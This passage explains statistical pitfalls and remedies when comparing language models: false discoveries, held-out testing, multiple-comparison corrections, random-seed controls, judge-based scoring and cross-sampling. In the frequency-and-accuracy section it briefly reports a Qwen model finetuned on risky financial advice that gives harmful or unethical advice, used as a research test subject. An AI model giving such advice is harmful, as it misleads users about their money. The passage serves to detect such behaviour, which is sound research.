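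*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) measured how often false differences appear by comparing coding agents with themselves. The researchers randomly split repeated runs of the same agent into two halves and compared the halves on six measures, such as the number of actions. The three measures with published error rates each showed a false difference about 6% of the time, but at least one of the six did so in 30.53% of splits. Three or more measures differed in only 0.78% of splits, compared with 96.7% of comparisons between different agents. Agreement between measures is therefore good evidence of a real difference if the measures are reasonably independent. LMdiff's plain and clamped rank differences are not independent, because they are identical for every token that both models rank in their top 50.

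### How often people see patterns in noise

*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people cope with this problem. The researchers used artificial datasets, so they knew which patterns were real. More than 60% of the insights that participants reported were false. According to *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021), the participants were 28 moderately experienced analysts, so beginners can't account for all the errors.

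The rate depends on the task. Sarma and colleagues contrast this result with an experiment by Battle and Heer, in which people answered specific questions about a dataset and got at most 25% wrong. LMdiff's users are more like the people in the 60% experiment, because they look for anything interesting instead of answering specific questions.

Sarma and colleagues also tested whether a better display helps. Participants saw 12, 16 or 20 charts at once and had to pick the sales regions that were profitable on average. Each chart showed the profits of 20 of a region's 200 stores. Better decisions earned participants more pay. People who saw only the individual data points did worse than statistical tests run on each chart without correcting for the number of charts. People who saw confidence intervals or probability curves did better than the uncorrected tests, but worse than tests with a standard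 correction.

Like the charts of individual points, LMdiff shows the models' values without showing how much they would vary by chance. One improvement would be to add a second histogram behind the corpus histogram, showing the differences between two models that should be equivalent.

### Separate texts for finding and for testing

*VizRec* (2018), a paper on software that recommends charts, calls testing on an independent sample the simplest and safest remedy. To do this when comparing language models, the reader splits the corpus before anyone looks at it, explores one half freely, writes down a few hypotheses, and tests them on the other half. Even if the top 50 texts in the explored half were strange, they have no influence on the texts in the other half.

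The split has to keep related texts together. If two copies of a news story land in different halves, the hypothesis is partly tested on the same text it came from. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* therefore keeps all answers to the same prompt on the same side. One language model proposes a difference between the two models being compared. A second reads this hypothesis and a new answer, without being told which model wrote the answer, and scores from 0 to 100 whether the answer better fits the description of one model or the other. A statistical test then checks whether the scores separate the two models.

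For a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, an average of 108 of 135 hypotheses passed on a set of prompts about personality and values. On the same prompts, 41 of 135 passed for a model in which the researchers had edited ten facts, and none passed for a model trained to forget Harry Potter. About 10 of 50 passed for the Harry Potter model on a different set of prompts, asking for completions about people and other subjects, but the difference between the two models' answers was small. A random answer from the model the hypothesis described outscored a random answer from the other model only about 59% of the time, where 50% would be chance.

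A description can pass such a test without being correct. In another experiment, the researchers instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a persona and left the other copy alone. They looked for differences between the copies on 35 sets of prompts written for other personas. Nearly every set produced a hypothesis that passed, but only 65% produced one that named the persona. Hypotheses from the other sets typically described a related but vaguer trait, which was enough to tell the two copies apart but didn't explain what made them different.

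The edited model also shows why a test should include whole answers. Its probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token had hardly changed on the personality questions, but its longer answers drifted towards Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the edited facts was about Tirana, the Albanian capital.

### Correcting for the number of tests

If 20 wrong hypotheses are tested on held-out texts at the 5% level, on average about one will still pass by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 hypotheses has to pass at 0.25%. This limits the chance of any false success to at most 5%, but it also rejects many true hypotheses.

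The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the expected share of false hypotheses among those that pass. One sorts the *p*-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no difference) from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

Here *m* is the number of tests and *q* is the share of false hypotheses one will tolerate. The first *k* hypotheses pass. Suppose *q* is 0.05 and five hypotheses have *p*-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. Without a correction four would pass, and with Bonferroni only one would.

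These corrections work only if *m* counts every comparison made. *VizRec* points out that the standard methods assume the analyst chose the tests before seeing the data. A reader who skims 400 texts, notices five patterns and tests them on the same 400 texts has implicitly made far more than five comparisons. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) proposes counting every chart the user views as a hypothesis, unless the user says otherwise. By that rule, each of the 400 texts would count, and a Bonferroni correction would require a *p*-value of at most 0.000125.

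Zgraggen and colleagues found that correcting for every comparison a person made, including those that led to no insight, could work about as well as using a separate validation dataset. But this correction requires a record of every comparison. Text for language models is easy to get, so holding some back for the test is usually simpler, and then only the hypotheses tested on it count towards *m*.

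### A control pair that differs only in random seed

Testing on held-out texts protects against patterns that appear by chance in one set of texts, but it doesn't show that the finetuning data caused the difference. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which software generates from a starting number called the *seed*. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds will differ consistently on some words, even in new texts.

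*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between small Pythia models that differed only in seed. The models' predictions were similar on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", and less similar on rare tokens and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the predictions were further apart at the end of training than at the start, when every model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary.

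Seed noise can mislead people who read coloured text, because it falls on the words that look most meaningful. A reader who saw a few names and technical terms in strong colours would suspect a difference in subject knowledge, but two models that differ only in their random seed could easily produce the same picture. This could happen with words like the language names in the finetuned GPT-2 example.

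*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) gives rough sizes for KL divergences between models. The estimates are based on the probabilities that models gave to 10,000 texts, and are divided by the length of the texts.

| Pair of models | KL divergence, in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Pythia 410M with different seeds | About 0.1 |
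| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| Base and finetuned model | 0.40 (median) |
| Original and 8-bit quantized copy | 0.44 (median) |

Even 0.1 bits per byte is a large difference for a single text. Kishino and colleagues' estimate is half the variance, across texts, of the gap between the two models' log-probabilities. Their texts averaged 972 bytes, so 0.1 bits per byte corresponds to a typical gap of about 11.6 nats. The probabilities that two models differing only in seed assign to a text of this length therefore typically differ by a factor of about 100,000.

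The divergence grows with the square of the gap, so the median finetuned pair has four times the divergence but only about twice the typical gap. On many single texts, the difference between a base model and a finetuned model would therefore not stand out from the difference between two models trained from different seeds. The comparison is loose because the finetuned pairs included many kinds of model, and Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models agree more across seeds.

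An older experiment shows how to subtract this noise. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) wanted to know whether a larger BERT model does worse than a smaller one on some questions. Comparing one model of each size would not have settled this, because two copies of BERT-Base with different finetuning seeds gave different predictions for about 8% of the questions, although their overall accuracies differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

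They therefore pretrained ten models of each size, finetuned each model five times, and combined each model's five runs into one set of predictions. On 4.22% of the questions, the large models were at least 40 percentage points less accurate than the smallest ones. To see how often chance produces such a gap, they formed two mixed groups, each with five large models and five small ones. These groups did not differ systematically, and a gap of that size and direction appeared on only 0.35% of the questions. Subtracting 0.35% from 4.22% shows that the large models were truly worse on at least 3.87% of the questions, even though they were 10 percentage points more accurate overall.

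With the same models, a Benjamini–Hochberg correction established only 1.9%. For the two largest sizes, it established nothing, while the control made from mixed groups established 1.2%. A control made from the models themselves can therefore detect differences that a general correction misses.

One can finetune the base model twice on the same data with different seeds and keep only the differences that both copies show. A third copy, finetuned for just as long on ordinary text, would show which changes any further training causes. This is practical for a small open model, but an outside auditor can't retrain a commercial model.

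An auditor may not need a control pair. A company about to release a model wants to know what that model does, and an unwanted behaviour affects users just as much whether it came from the random seed or the data. A test on held-out texts is enough for that purpose. The control pair is necessary when the hypothesis is about the cause, for instance that training on language-processing papers makes models worse at predicting the names of languages.

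### Frequency and accuracy on held-out prompts

Kempf and colleagues used 1,000 prompts to find hypotheses and another 500 to test them. For each of the 500, a language model acting as judge read the hypothesis and both models' answers, and decided which answer showed the behaviour more strongly, or that neither did. Let *J* be 1 if the judge picked the model that the hypothesis predicted, −1 if it picked the other model, and 0 if it picked neither. With *n* prompts, the two measures are

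$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\#\{J \neq 0\}}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\#\{J = 1\}}{\#\{J \neq 0\}}$$

Frequency measures how often the behaviour comes up. Accuracy measures how often the hypothesis gets the direction right in those cases. A hypothesis with no information about the direction would have an accuracy of about 50%.

One hypothesis was that the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite uses tables more than the stable version does. The hypothesis had a frequency of 11.4% and an accuracy of 96.5%. These figures are consistent with it applying to 57 of the 500 pairs and predicting the direction correctly in 55 of them. If a coin toss had decided each direction, the probability of a result at least this good would be about one in 90 trillion, so no plausible correction for the number of hypotheses would change the conclusion.

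The table gives four more hypotheses. The "Qwen" rows compare Qwen2.5-7B with a copy finetuned on risky financial advice. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Hypothesis | Frequency | Accuracy | Pairs with the behaviour | In the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini preview uses tables | 11.4% | 96.5% | 57 | 55 |
| Gemini preview uses clear headings and sections | 87.4% | 70.0% | 437 | 306 |
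| Gemini stable prefers continuous narrative | 15.6% | 84.6% | 78 | 66 |
| Finetuned Qwen gives harmful or unethical advice | 3.4% | 100% | 17 | 17 |
| Finetuned Qwen gives shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 413 | 389 |

The harmful-advice hypothesis shows why there are two measures. Earlier work combined them into one score, equal to the number of right predictions of direction minus the number of wrong ones, divided by *n*. Harmful advice gets a score of 0.034, while shorter answers, the less important finding, get 0.730, which is more than 20 times higher. Kempf and colleagues also note that a behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs, always in the predicted direction, gets the same score (0.1) as one that appears in every pair with an accuracy of 55%.

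An accuracy of 100% on only 17 pairs is compatible with a lower true accuracy. A hypothesis with a true accuracy of 84% would still get all 17 right about one time in 20. There is no doubt about which model gives the worse advice more often, but showing that the original model never does would require more prompts on which the behaviour appears.

A typical hypothesis scores lower on held-out data than the best examples do. Average accuracy was above 87% for the two model organisms. For the two Gemini versions, it was 63.4% when a language model listed the differences and 72.3% when the method used another model's internal features. Many of the Gemini hypotheses therefore described a tendency that was weak or hard to judge, even though each came from a pattern in the first 1,000 prompts.

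### Checking the judge with a direct count

These scores depend on the judge. Kempf and colleagues didn't tell it which model the hypothesis favoured, and they swapped the order of the answers at random. But they told it to go through a list of tie-breakers before answering "neither". This probably raises the frequency of broad hypotheses and lowers their accuracy, because the judge has to choose between nearly equal answers. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also helped write the hypotheses, so it could share their blind spots.

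Where possible, a direct count is better because it doesn't rely on a model's judgement. Kempf and colleagues used a simple program to detect tables by their syntax, and found them in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. This increase of 13.2 percentage points is reasonably close to the judge's frequency of 11.4%. A similar count confirmed that the finetuned Qwen model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496.

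"Continuous narrative" is harder for a program to count, and the judge can be inconsistent about subtle traits, as it was about the missed gender assumption. For such traits, people should read at least a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

A hypothesis can also be true without being useful. Three language models rated how interesting each hypothesis would be if confirmed, and the table hypothesis got 1 out of 5, the lowest possible score. Formatting differences, which also dominated the fork-token test, are easy to confirm because they are concrete.

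### Swapping tokens between the models

A held-out test can show that two models differ in their behaviour, but not which token differences produce the change. To find out, one has to intervene. The Qwen team did this in *Sparse but Critical* with a method called *cross-sampling*. One model writes an answer, and at each position the software computes the JS divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. Wherever this exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, the other model chooses the token:

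$$x_t \sim \begin{cases} p_{\text{other}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) & \text{if } D_{\mathrm{JS}} > \varepsilon \\ p_{\text{writer}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The writer then continues from the new token. The researchers also limited the number of interventions, after which the writer finished alone. They varied this limit to see how accuracy changed with more interventions.

The test was run in both directions with Qwen2.5-32B and its two versions trained by reinforcement learning. If the differences at these positions cause the gain in mathematics, substituting the trained model's tokens should improve the base model's answers, and substituting the base model's tokens should make the trained model's answers worse. The table shows how many substituted tokens each model needed to roughly match the other's accuracy.

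| Competition | Writer | Chooses at high divergence | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.86%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | SimpleRL | 13 (1.53%) | 5.3% | Over 14% |
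| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 31 (4.73%) | 12.7% | Under 4% |

The counts exclude interventions where both models chose the same token. When SimpleRL helped the base model on AIME 2024, the software intervened about 75 times per answer and changed 38 tokens.

The results in both directions are strong evidence that the high-divergence positions account for most of the gain. The changes from training were sparse, which on its own could have meant that they were unimportant. Accuracy also rose and fell gradually with the number of interventions, so the gain didn't depend on a single token.

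Part of the result follows from the method. If the trained model chose every token, the answer would be its own, so lowering the threshold far enough must recover its accuracy. The paper proves a version of this for a rule based on KL divergence. The divergence between the mixed answers and the intervening model's own answers is at most the threshold $\varepsilon$ times the average number of positions without an intervention. With a threshold of 0.03 and 900 such positions, this limit is 27 nats, which is too loose to guarantee similar accuracy. The small number of tokens required is therefore a finding about these models and doesn't follow from the proof.

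As a control, the researchers also intervened at random positions, and accuracy improved only slowly. This control is weaker than it looks because the two models would usually choose the same token at a random position, and the comparison counts these interventions even though they change nothing. A fairer test would change equal numbers of tokens at high-divergence positions and at other uncertain positions.

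On AIME 2025, the mixture of the base model and SimpleRL scored over 14%, compared with 12.7% for SimpleRL alone. The researchers suggest that the mixture may avoid some of the trained model's mistakes. With 32 answers to each of 30 problems, a difference of little more than one percentage point could easily be chance, especially since it comes from the best part of a curve.

Cross-sampling also doesn't produce a description in words. The swapped tokens often look interchangeable, so a reader who checked them one by one would find few apparent mistakes. The experiment shows that the choices matter together, but not what, if anything, they have in common.

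Having one model write part of another's reply can test an existing hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that a finetuned model praises more business plans because of how it opens its replies. The base model can write the first few tokens of each reply, and the finetuned model can write the rest. If praise falls to the base model's level, the openings were responsible. If the finetuned model still praises the plans, the hypothesis is wrong, even if the token-by-token comparison strongly highlighted the first word.
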